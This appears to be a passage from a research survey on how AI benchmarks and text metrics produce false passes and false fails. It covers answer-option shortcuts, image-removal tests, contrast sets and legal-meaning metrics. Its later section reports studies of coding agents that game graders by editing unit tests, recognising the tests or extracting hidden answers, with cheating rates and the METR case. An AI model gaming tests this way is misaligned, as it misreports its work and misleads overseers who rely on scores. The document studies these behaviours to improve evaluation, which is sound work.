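MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options for it, raising the number of options per question from four to ten. This made guessing less likely to succeed, but it also made the right option easier to pick out. The trained model scored 14 points above chance on MMLU and 31 points above chance on MMLU-Pro. Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written options are making the problem worse in general.

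Multiple choice can also produce false passes when an ordinary model sees the full question. Qwen2.5-7B answered hard problems from the MATH benchmark twice, once by choosing an option and once by writing out its own answer, which a program can check. The two results agreed only weakly (0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In 85 per cent of the mismatches, the model chose the right option but failed to solve the problem on its own. These are false passes if the target capability is solving the problem.

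Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*. Large models did significantly better with answer options than without them if they could reason after seeing the options. When models had to finish reasoning before the options appeared, their multiple-choice scores remained a good indicator of how well they answered without options.

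### Image questions without the images

Medical benchmarks have been especially vulnerable to shortcuts. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from diagnostic questions drawn from two medical journals. GPT-5's score fell from 80.9 to 67.6 per cent on the *New England Journal of Medicine* questions, but only from 86.6 to 82.9 per cent on the *JAMA* questions.

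A small drop in accuracy when the image is removed isn't always a fault, because the questions also describe the patient, and a good doctor might reach the diagnosis from the description. Gu and colleagues therefore picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66.3 per cent of them right with the image and 37.7 per cent without it, still well above the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

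They then replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, which should make a question easier. GPT-5's score rose to 90.9 per cent with the image but fell to 20 per cent, exactly chance, without it. Its earlier advantage without the image seems to have come from the original combination of options, which the model may have seen in training.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models on six benchmarks with the images removed, without telling the models. The models often described images they had never received, and on average they kept 70 to 80 per cent of their normal accuracy.

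That figure overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, which has microscope images and five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5 per cent with the images and 43.8 per cent without them, so it kept 71 per cent of its accuracy. Subtracting the 20 points expected from guessing from both scores reduces that share to 57 per cent. The distortion is larger for yes-or-no questions, such as those in the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD. A model that normally scores 75 per cent on them would keep two thirds of its accuracy by guessing at random.

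The clearest false pass in *Mirage* comes from a language model with 3 billion parameters that can't process images. The researchers trained it on questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. Although it couldn't see the X-rays, it beat all the leading multimodal models they compared it with on new test questions, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. The radiologists hadn't practised on some 573,000 questions from the same source, as the model had, so that comparison was uneven.

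The result of an image-removal test depends on what the researchers tell the model. GPT-5.1 did worse when researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Without this warning, it scored higher in 23 of 30 subject categories in MMMU-Pro and lower in 5. Researchers who ask for a guess may therefore miss some shortcuts. Refusals can also hide shortcuts. GPT-4o scored 3.4 per cent on Gu and colleagues' 175 questions because it usually declined to answer without the image. Declining is sensible, but it makes the benchmark look harder to solve without the images than it is.

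Not every medical benchmark has this weakness. On *MedRealMM* (2026), which is drawn from online medical consultations in China, giving leading models the patients' images raises their scores by 14 to 20 points, in some cases nearly doubling them.

### Do ordinary models take the shortcut?

A model that receives the whole item may ignore the shortcut, as Srikanth and Rudinger found when they rewrote premises and the model changed many of its answers. Lotfinia and colleagues similarly kept each question but replaced the X-ray with another patient's, which either matched the original on the finding in question or showed the opposite. A model that looks for the finding should keep its answer when the new X-ray matches and change it when the new X-ray shows the opposite.

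Gemma-4-26B, a general-purpose model, changed 53.6 per cent of its correct answers when a new X-ray showed the opposite finding and 22.3 per cent when it showed the same one, so the image clearly influenced its answers. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0 and 13.6 per cent, so a new image changed some of its answers, but the finding shown made little difference. Four of the eight systems used the finding in the image, but even they kept about half of their originally correct answers when the finding was reversed.

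Removing the X-rays would have been less informative. Gemma-4-26B declined to answer any question about a finding when it had no image, and those refusals are weak evidence of how it had answered with one.

Pacchiardi and colleagues looked for shortcut use in results from 44 language models. They first trained classifiers on 19 benchmarks for legal, causal, moral and other reasoning, using mostly counts of single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Such a classifier can't follow an argument. They measured its success with Cohen's kappa:

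κ = (accuracy − accuracy expected by chance) ÷ (1 − accuracy expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that always gives the same answer. The best classifier scored above 0.2 on nine of the benchmarks and above 0.6 on two of those, one about corporate lobbying and one about spatial relations.

Pacchiardi and colleagues then compared how well the language models did on items the classifier had got right and items it had got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did better on the first group. The evidence is modest, with adjusted p-values between 0.059 and 0.089, and the researchers call it inconclusive because the predictable items might also be easier for a model that reasons properly. The same doubt applies to an earlier comparison by Gururangan and colleagues. The best inference model they tested correctly answered 93.4 per cent of the SNLI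 items that their hypothesis-only classifier had solved and 72.7 per cent of the rest. They took this to mean that the model relied heavily on the workers' habits, but the remaining items may have been harder.

Training is one likely way models pick up shortcuts. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, trained a video model on 10,000 questions built from the same templates as VSI-Bench, a benchmark about spatial relations in videos. The model's score on the benchmark rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. The benefit of seeing the videos grew by only 1.6 points, so the model had probably learned mostly which answers such questions tend to have.

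### When guessing the question is a skill

Balepur and colleagues argue that success on partial input is not always a flaw. They read 180 explanations that three models had written while answering ARC items from the options alone. In some, the model relied on a shallow cue, for example choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When a model tried to work out the question and picked the right option, its reconstructed question matched the real one in meaning 83 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent when it picked a wrong option.

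*BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example of four answer options shown without their question: Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the soda can because it's the only drink. It might also infer from the other three, which are hard to dispose of, that the question is about recycling, and answer that. *BenchMarker* treats only the first route as a fault in the item. It has models guess the missing question and uses another language model to check whether the guess matches.

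A model's explanation may not describe how it chose its answer. The models' explanations passed three standard checks, including one in which the researchers planted cues among the options and the models mentioned them, but Balepur and colleagues treat the explanations as soft evidence. They also can't rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training, although no reconstructed question matched the original word for word.

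Whether these successes are false passes depends on the target capability. If ARC is supposed to measure knowledge of science, a model that infers the recycling question and answers it has shown some of that knowledge. If ARC is supposed to measure how well a model answers people's questions, the success is weaker evidence, since people seldom supply four possible answers.

Image benchmarks have the same problem. Brown and colleagues report that GPT-4o answers 52.3 per cent of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a set of college-level problems with pictures, without seeing the pictures. When they trained a smaller text-only model on some of the MMMU questions, it did no better on the rest than it had before training. They conclude that success without the pictures comes mostly from general knowledge rather than from patterns in the test. They still count it as a shortcut, which is reasonable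 because they want to measure vision, and a model that answers from general knowledge doesn't need to use the pictures.

### When the baseline fails

A partial-input baseline, which is a model shown only part of each question, may do badly only because nobody has trained it to find the shortcut. Models could answer up to 70 per cent of HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a text continues, from the options alone. Researchers then selected a subset, GoldenSwag, intended as an improvement, and models given only the options scored lower on it. Chandak and colleagues later trained their options-only model on both, and it scored 87 per cent on HellaSwag and 93 per cent on GoldenSwag.

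Brown and colleagues recommend that designers train a text-only model on the test set before releasing the benchmark. They split the test into five parts, train the model on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until they have scored it on every part. Before training, their model scored close to chance on both MMStar (24.2 per cent), whose designers had selected questions that need the image, and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench (25.5 per cent). After training, it scored 29.5 per cent on MMStar and 39.1 per cent on VSI-Bench. The scores before training would not have revealed this difference between the benchmarks.

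Some of the patterns are easy to find. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer 2. In CV-Bench, another vision benchmark, 64 distance questions involve books, and the books are the closer of the two objects in 60 of them. Even a trained model may miss other patterns, so its score is only a lower limit on what a better model could exploit.

Deleting the items that a baseline solves can create new shortcuts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every false hypothesis containing "no" would make the word a sign that a hypothesis is not false. They suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

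Asadi and colleagues delete every question that any of the models under comparison answers correctly without the image. This removed 77.0 per cent of MicroVQA, and GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 per cent on the remainder, down from 61.5. Neither number is a good measure of how flawed MicroVQA was. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49 per cent of the questions, so the rule would delete about half of them by luck alone. The rule also keeps only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image, which may be why its score fell below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues advise against reading the cleaned scores as absolute measures, or comparing them with those of models that took no part in the cleaning.

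## Test items that change the meaning and keep the surface

A partial-input baseline removes part of a test item. Srikanth and Rudinger instead rewrote premises so that the correct label changed. Other researchers change the correct answer with much smaller edits that keep nearly all the words the same.

### Contrast sets

The idea of testing systems on nearly identical items was already around when Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed making such edits a normal part of building a benchmark. The people who build a dataset would edit some of its test items by hand, in small ways that usually change the answer. For example, in one image benchmark, a sentence about two chow dogs facing each other is true of its picture. Changing "two" to "three", or "chow dogs" to "cats", makes the sentence false.

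The edited versions of an item form a *contrast set*. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, and models did up to 25 per cent worse on them than on the original items. Making roughly 1,000 edited items took about a week of one person's work.

They also proposed a stricter score, *contrast consistency*, which credits a model only if it gets every item in a set right. Suppose each set has a true sentence and a version made false by changing one word. A model that ignores that word gives the same answer for both sentences, so its accuracy is 50 per cent and its contrast consistency is zero.

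Adversarial examples, by contrast, change the input in a way that changes a model's answer but not the correct answer. Gardner and colleagues advise against using a model to choose the edits, because the items would then reflect that model's weaknesses. They also warn that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power". A model that fails them lacks the ability, but a model that passes may still fail on edits nobody thought of.

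### Identical and unrelated pairs

The same kind of edit can test a metric. Many metrics for generated text score how close two texts are in meaning. For instance, someone who uses a language model to rewrite insurance clauses in plain language needs to know whether the new clause means the same as the old one. Here, a false pass is a high score for a rewrite that changed the meaning, and a false fail is a low score for a rewrite that kept it.

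*LexFlip* describes two checks that researchers currently run on metrics of legal meaning. A sentence paired with itself must get the highest score, and a sentence paired with an unrelated one must get the lowest. A metric that only counts shared words also passes both checks, because identical sentences share all their words and unrelated sentences share few.

*Token Jaccard* is a metric of this kind. It divides the number of different words that two sentences have in common by the number of different words in the two sentences together:

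J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

Token Jaccard is 1 for identical sentences and close to 0 for unrelated ones, so any score that rises and falls with it will also pass checks on identical and unrelated pairs. Replacing "must" with "may" in a sentence of 30 different words turns a duty into a permission, but the two versions still share 29 of their 31 distinct words, so their token Jaccard is 0.94.

### Reversing the law with one edit

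*LexFlip* consists of 373 edits that change the meaning of sentences from two Quebec statutes, the Automobile Insurance Act and the Highway Safety Code. Some replace *doit* (must) with *peut* (may). Others remove a negation, swap the insurer and the insured, multiply an amount by ten, or change "before" to "after". Mean token Jaccard similarity between the original and edited sentences is 0.93, and no pair is below 0.75. An automatic check of the French filtered out ungrammatical sentences, because grammatical errors could affect a metric's score independently of the change in meaning.

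The paper measures a metric's response with the *margin fraction*:

margin fraction = (m(s, s) − m(s, s′)) ÷ (m(s, s) − m(s, u))

- m(a, b) is the score the metric gives when it compares sentence a with sentence b.
- s is the original sentence.
- s′ is the edited sentence, which has a different legal effect.
- u is an unrelated sentence from the same statutes.

The margin fraction is the drop in a metric's score when an edit changes the law, divided by the drop when an unrelated sentence replaces the original. The division is necessary because different metrics' scores fall in different parts of their scales. A margin fraction of 1 means that the metric scores the edited sentence as low as an unrelated one, and 0 means that the edit made no difference to the score.

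BERTScore compares texts using a language model's internal representations of their words. The version based on the French model CamemBERTv2 gives an average of 1.000 to identical pairs, 0.982 to edited pairs and 0.193 to unrelated pairs:

(1.000 − 0.982) ÷ (1.000 − 0.193) = 0.018 ÷ 0.807 ≈ 0.022

Bidirectional inference uses a natural language inference model to estimate how likely it is that the original entails the new sentence, and how likely it is that the new sentence entails the original. The metric is the lower of the two probabilities. If the new sentence adds something, the original doesn't entail it, and if it leaves something out, it doesn't entail the original. The averages are 0.784, 0.265 and 0.010:

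(0.784 − 0.265) ÷ (0.784 − 0.010) = 0.519 ÷ 0.774 ≈ 0.67

| Metric | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Margin fraction | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional inference | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 | 93.3% |
| Prompted language model | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 | 86.3% |
| Token Jaccard | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 | 99.2% |
| BERTScore-CamemBERTv2 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 | 100% |
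| Length difference | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.718 | 0.011 | 11.3% |

*LexFlip* tested seven metrics that use internal representations of words or sentences, and their margin fractions were between 0.022 and 0.039. All seven responded less to the change in the law than a plain count of shared words did. A margin fraction of 0.022 is too low on any reasonable view, though it isn't obvious what a good metric should score, since a clause with the wrong amount is still closer to the original than a clause about something else.

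### Two misleading checks

The last column of the table gives the share of items on which the identical pair scored higher than the edited pair. All seven metrics reached 100 per cent, but the column treats all falls in the score alike, so a fall from 1.000 to 0.982 counts the same as a fall to zero.

Anyone checking a rewritten clause needs a pass mark for its score. A harmless rewrite also scores below 1, and probably well below 0.982 if it changes many words. A pass mark low enough to accept that rewrite would also accept a clause that says the opposite of the original. Ranking accuracy also puts bidirectional inference and the prompted language model below all seven of these metrics, although the scores of those two fell much further when the law changed.

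The identical-pair check is also misleading. The inference model gave an average probability of only 0.78 that a sentence entails itself. Metrics are supposed to reach 99 per cent on this check, and the inference model did so on only 1.3 per cent of the items. The check would therefore have excluded the inference model, which had the highest margin fraction. *LexFlip* recommends reporting the result but not using it to reject metrics. That seems right, though 0.78 is still a fault, since every sentence entails itself.

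The margin fraction also varied with the kind of edit. Averaged over all 13 scorers in the study, it was 0.333 for removing a negation, 0.241 for changing "must" to "may", and 0.035 for swapping the insurer and the insured. Nine of the scorers hardly responded to the edits overall, so these averages are weak evidence of which edits the inference model can detect.

### Comparison with human ratings

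The usual way to validate a text metric is to see how well it predicts human ratings. *LexFlip* sets four requirements for a metric of legal meaning, and three of them concern this comparison:

1. Measure how well one human rater predicts the others, to know what a good correlation is.
2. Convert every metric to the human rating scale in the same way before comparing errors.
3. Include a baseline that uses only surface features, such as length.
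4. Test the metric on items where the legal effect changes and the wording stays almost the same.

The paper applies the first three to FRJUDGE, a set of 297 insurance clauses that GPT-4 Turbo had simplified. Five law students rated from 1 to 10 how well each simplified clause kept the legal meaning. They disagreed a great deal: three gave an average rating of 7.61, and the other two gave 4.34. The correlation between one student's ratings and the mean of the other four averaged 0.597.

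*LexFlip* calls this the human ceiling for one annotator, but a metric can exceed it without being better than a lawyer. The mean of five ratings is easier to predict than any one student's ratings because it is less noisy. *LexFlip* estimates that a metric could reach a correlation of about 0.90 with that mean.

| Scorer | Correlation with ratings | Margin fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | 0.755 | 0.370 |
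| Length difference | 0.641 | 0.011 |
| BERTScore-FlauBERT | 0.482 | 0.035 |
| Bidirectional inference | 0.395 | 0.670 |

The difference in length between the two clauses predicted the ratings better than any metric based on representations or inference. Trivial baselines give the same kind of result on whole benchmarks. Length predicted the ratings because the rating scheme deducts a point for each error, and the most common error was omission, which shortens a clause. But replacing "must" with "may" hardly changes the length, so the length difference is nearly useless on the edited statutes. Anyone choosing a metric by its correlation with the ratings would have preferred length difference to bidirectional inference.

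The prompted language model, a DeepSeek model, scored each pair using the students' rating scheme. It gave 10.00 to identical pairs, 1.06 to unrelated pairs and 6.69 to pairs in which the edit had changed the law. The third score is probably high partly because the scheme treats a reversal as a single error. In a comparison of prompts, removing the list of error types raised the margin fraction from 0.421 to 0.687. The model also gave 4.72 when "may" replaced "must" and 8.02 when "must" replaced "may", though both edits change the law.

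*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation. Of those from 2025, 46 per cent used a language model to judge text, up from less than 1 per cent before 2023. Only 16 per cent of the 2025 papers checked such a judge against human ratings. The DeepSeek result suggests that even this check can miss a serious weakness.

It is unclear whether human ratings and edited items generally favour the same metrics. Across the 13 scorers in *LexFlip*, the rank correlation between the two kinds of evidence was 0.24 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to 0.75). With so few scorers, the true relationship could be strongly positive or moderately negative. The evidence also comes from different texts, one kind from statutes and the other from insurance clauses.

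In *MENLI* (2022), general text metrics that did well on edited texts similarly seemed to do worse on standard benchmarks, but the correlation between the two sets of results rose to 0.60 when the researchers left out metrics based on inference. Adding a small weight for inference to an existing metric improved its results on both kinds of test, so designers can improve one without sacrificing the other.

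### Paraphrase controls

*LexFlip* acknowledges several limits. No lawyers rated the edits, so the claim that each one changes the law is the author's own judgement, though it is hard to dispute for "must" and "may". The edits also follow a few templates, which a designer could tune a metric to recognise. Inference models are trained on many negations and similar contrasts, so the high margin fraction of bidirectional inference may reflect familiarity with these forms more than sensitivity to their legal effect.

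The study also has no control with edits that preserve meaning. Bidirectional inference scores fell sharply when a one-word edit changed the law, but replacing a word with a synonym might also lower them. The missing control matters less for the seven metrics with low margin fractions, because their scores barely moved.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 per cent of its answers. When they instead reworded a sentence in each question and left the gender alone, it changed 14.1 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Without the rewording as a control, the first result could be mistaken for evidence of gender bias.

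Their method has four steps:

1. Make the edit of interest and measure what share of the words it changes.
2. Have a language model paraphrase the original text, changing about the same share of words and keeping the meaning.
3. Measure how much the tested model's output changes after each edit.
4. Test whether the edit of interest has a larger effect than the paraphrase.

The items being compared must have the same amount of rewording, because paraphrases that alter more words change more answers. On a question about whether a patient could manage at home, Llama-3.1-8B changed 6 per cent of its answers when the paraphrase altered 5 per cent of the words, and 14 per cent when the paraphrase altered 60 per cent.

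Yang and colleagues used this method to repeat an earlier study of medical advice, which had concluded that language models are sensitive to a patient's gender and style of writing. Only 5 of their 120 tests were significant, and all 5 involved the smaller of two Llama models and edits that made the language more colourful. None of the gender edits had a significant effect.

A strict test can miss real effects, so one experiment used an edit that should obviously matter, swapping the patient's gender and then asking whether the patient was male. The two models changed 87 and 96 per cent of their answers, far more than after a paraphrase. In another experiment, changing a short biography from male to female made the models slightly less likely to identify the person as a professor rather than a nurse. The method detected this bias even though the edit changed very few answers.

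Paraphrases can accidentally change the meaning, which makes the control edits more disruptive than they should be and a real effect harder to detect. The medical study also used only 100 patient descriptions. The gender effect was too small to distinguish from the effect of rewording, but this does not show that gender had no effect.

The same control would work for *LexFlip*. Each sentence could have a second edit that changes as many words as the legal edit but keeps the legal meaning. A metric of legal meaning should fall much further after the legal edit than after the second one.

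### Keeping the meaning and changing the surface

Harmless edits can also reveal false fails. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested six metrics that check whether a summary agrees with its source. GPT-4o rewrote human-written summaries in seven ways meant to preserve the facts, and the paper compared the metrics' scores before and after.

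Paraphrasing changed scores most for summaries of judgments from the European Court of Human Rights. The average score fell from 0.52 to 0.38 for the metric AlignScore and from 0.33 to 0.21 for SummaC-Conv, but hardly changed for MiniCheck (0.84 to 0.85) and UniEval (0.82 to 0.86). For summaries of science fiction stories and computer science papers, no metric's average changed by more than 0.04.

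Some of the other apparent false fails are doubtful. GPT-4o also rewrote the summaries with negations meant to be logically equivalent, such as "not inexpensive" for "expensive". On the legal summaries, MiniCheck's score fell from 0.84 to 0.40 and UniEval's from 0.82 to 0.39. Mujahid and colleagues treat these drops as a weakness of the metrics.

But an automatic check found that 54 to 68 per cent of the negated sentences contradicted the original summary, compared with at most 2.3 per cent of the paraphrased ones. Mujahid and colleagues reply that added negations naturally trigger such a check, and that the summary as a whole may still mean the same. Their own example makes this hard to believe, because the original says that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics and the supposedly equivalent version says that they do not. A low score for this version is correct.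 No human checked the rewrites, so nobody knows how many of the low scores are mistakes.

Stable scores are not enough to validate a metric either. A metric that gave every summary 0.8 would pass every paraphrase test, because its score would never change. It would fail on the Quebec statutes, where the score should drop. *MENLI* combines the two tests by giving a metric a faithful paraphrase and a near copy with a different meaning, and checking whether the paraphrase scores higher. It suggests that metrics are most likely to score the near copy higher when the paraphrase looks very different from the original.

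### Correct answers that disagree with a reference

Researchers also score a model's response by comparing it with a reference text. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) tested whether responses that agree with the reference also tend to be correct. Eight models answered 11,465 questions from five benchmarks, first with full reasoning and then without articles, prepositions and conjunctions. The full response served as the reference for the short one. The two counted as agreeing if an inference model judged that each entailed the other.

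If people used agreement as a metric of correctness, the four possible results would be:

| | Agrees with the reference | Disagrees with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Correct pass | False fail |
| Wrong answer | False pass | Correct fail |

For six of the models, 51.9 per cent of the short responses were correct but disagreed with the reference. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a small reasoning model, had about 19 per cent of its responses in that cell and 21 per cent in the false-pass cell. Only 30 to 63 per cent of its full responses were correct, depending on the benchmark, so many short responses may have agreed with the reference by repeating the reference's mistake.

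The 51.9 per cent is a poor measure of how often the meaning changed. For example, one question was whether a theme-park attraction is a roller coaster. The full response explains why it is, and the short one is just "Yes", which cannot entail the explanation. When Adeyemi and colleagues compared the short responses with the correct answer instead of the full response, only 11.4 per cent were correct but disagreed.

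They also cut each full response to the length of the short one, and the share rose from 51.9 to 80.4 per cent. They conclude that length does not explain the disagreement. This is unconvincing because the models had been told to put their answer at the end of the full response, so cutting it would often remove the one statement the two responses shared.

Some of the disagreement comes from the inference model. Adeyemi and colleagues compressed texts by deleting words, and gave the model 70 pairs of equivalent texts at each level of compression. It failed to recognise 2.9 per cent of the pairs as equivalent when only function words were missing, 28.6 per cent when only nouns, verbs and numbers remained, and 50.0 per cent when the verbs were gone too. Deleting verbs probably changes the meaning of some sentences, so part of the last figure may be correct. Metrics based on inference, which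 did best on the Quebec statutes, can still produce many false fails when the wording changes enough. Adeyemi and colleagues therefore describe their result as a finding about surface text, and do not claim that the content of the responses changed.

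## Scores earned by exploiting the grader

The systems described so far could not change the procedure that scored them, but many newer ones can. An *agent* is a language model that can run commands and edit files, and a program on the same computer often scores its work. In a typical coding benchmark, the agent gets a description of a software fault and succeeds if the software then passes a set of *unit tests*, short programs that compare what the code does with what it should do. An agent may pass without repairing the fault, either by editing the tests or by writing code that recognises them and returns the expected results.

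Researchers call this *reward hacking*. The longest-answer program scores well by using a pattern already in the test items, whereas an agent that edits a test creates its own way to get a high score.

### Tasks that nobody can solve

The test results look the same whether the agent repaired the fault or tampered with the tests, so somebody normally has to read the agent's work to find out which it did. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by deliberately building a contradiction into each task so that no correct solution can pass. The contradiction provides independent grounds for judging every pass false, however capable the agent is.

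They took tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real software projects, and LiveCodeBench, which has self-contained programming problems. They then had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests in one of two ways:

- In a *one-off* task, one test expects the wrong result. If the description implies that a function should return 4, the test demands 5.
- In a *conflicting* task, the correct test stays and a second one contradicts it, so the function would have to return both 4 and 5.

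To catch faulty edits, they ran the altered SWE-bench tests on both the benchmark's correct repair and the unrepaired code. They dropped any task in which either passed, which removed 8.8 per cent of the one-off edits and 3.4 per cent of the conflicting ones. That left 349 SWE-bench tasks in each version. The 103 LiveCodeBench tasks had no standard solutions, so they were not checked this way.

The researchers tested eight models, which could read and edit the test files and submit up to ten times. They instructed the models not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. GPT-5 still passed 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones, compared with 50 per cent of the conflicting tasks for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49 per cent for o3. Pass rates were lower on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 passed 2.9 per cent of the one-off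 tasks.

These figures are pass rates on unsolvable tasks, so they don't measure what share of passes on ordinary tasks are false. Suppose an agent honestly solves 60 of 100 ordinary tasks and exploits the tests on half of the other 40. Its score is 80, and a quarter of its passes are false. Its pass rate on unsolvable tasks would predict that share only if it exploited the tests as often on tasks that are too hard for it as on tasks that nobody can solve. This is doubtful, because Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones.

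The rates also depend heavily on the instructions. GPT-5 cheated on 92 per cent of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks with the loosest wording and on 1 per cent with the strictest. The wording mattered less on SWE-bench, but letting agents hand a faulty task to a person cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 54 to 9 per cent. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, though models also solved fewer ordinary tasks. The pass rate for "incapable systems" in a likelihood ratio therefore has to come from the same instructions and tools as the score it is meant to interpret, because there is no fixed rate.

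### Is the task really unsolvable?

A few agents passed even when they couldn't see the tests. Most of them seem to have written code to handle unexpected tests, which hardly counts as exploiting the grader.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) left out 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting SWE-bench tasks because the alteration had unintentionally broken the test file, for example by stopping it from compiling. Both the correct repair and the unrepaired code fail a broken test file, so the quality check by Zhong and colleagues would not catch the fault. An agent that repairs such a file edits the tests for a good reason.

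*SpecGuard* (2026) checks directly whether the tests contradict a specification of what the software should do. An agent that can't see the tests writes the specification. The system then tries to show a conflict, either by formal proof or by running the specification. It has to assume that the original description is right.

Taking tools away gives researchers weaker grounds for calling a task infeasible. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) removes the tools that every successful run used, but an agent might still find a method that none of those runs tried.

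Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CheatBench* that inconsistent tests can lead an agent to repair the test and say so openly. The resulting pass is still false if the metric is supposed to count correct solutions, but it is poor evidence that the agent is dishonest.

### Newer models and other designs

In experiments with models from 2026, rates of cheating ranged from very low to very high. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna cheated in 7 per cent of cases when it worked alone. When the instructions added that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions did not include that sentence. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated. Claude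 Opus 5.5 also saw such cheats but reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

An agent's earlier work can also affect how often it cheats. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) first gave agents maintenance jobs in which a test was out of date and updating it was correct. The agents kept notes and then faced conflicting tasks from *ImpossibleBench*. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated 29 per cent of the time without its notes and 74 per cent with them, while Claude Fable 5's rate hardly changed. *The Troy Moment* (2026) studies such influences by keeping one impossible task fixed and varying what the agent is told about its peers, possible punishment and who is in charge.

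*CheatBench* uses tasks that look feasible rather than impossible ones. Each contains a planted opportunity to cheat, such as a file with the reference answer. In most categories, a language model or another classifier checks the record for attempts to use it. Averaged over ten kinds of task, the cheating rates of nine agents ranged from 11.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 per cent for Grok 4.7. Rates also varied widely between kinds of task for a single agent. GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 0 per cent in software engineering and 100 per cent in menial computation.

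This design is closer to ordinary work, but identifying exploits now depends on a classifier. For *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which also uses solvable tasks, researchers checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and put the classifier's false-positive rate at 6 per cent. The classifier also has to distinguish exploits from lucky passes. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes agents that passed undeservedly because the grader was too weak to detect a fault, with no sign that they had exploited it. Such a pass is evidence against the metric but provides little information about the agent.

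### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating can make it impossible to say how capable a model is. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some runs, the model extracted information about hidden tests or expected answers.

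| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating runs as failures. This keeps exploits from raising the score, but the failure is a false fail if the model could have done the task honestly. Counting the runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do and produces a score far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

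Excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a horizon of this length, so the interval runs from 13 hours to more than a year. The 11.3-hour and 71-hour figures also depend on METR having noticed the cheating, because a run with an undetected exploit counts as a success. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

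METR used evidence other than the metric, namely benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend, to conclude that the model's capability was not significantly beyond the state of the art. Better statistics can't recover how the model would have done without cheating, because the runs in which it cheated don't contain that information. To find out, METR would need to run those tasks again with the exploits closed off.

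### When a good metric becomes a target

A metric can track a capability well in every existing system but stop doing so once developers optimise for it. This is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, suppose the more helpful answers of today's chatbots tend to be longer. Length is then a fair indicator of helpfulness until somebody trains a chatbot to write long answers.

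Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect for *reward models* in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A reward model predicts which of two responses a person would prefer, and developers use its scores to train other models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score, the *gold* score, as the truth. They then trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on preference labels from the gold model, and optimised responses to score highly on these proxies. The gold model provided an independent check, since it could score every response while the optimisation used only the proxy.

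They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, a model writes n responses and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In *reinforcement learning*, training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

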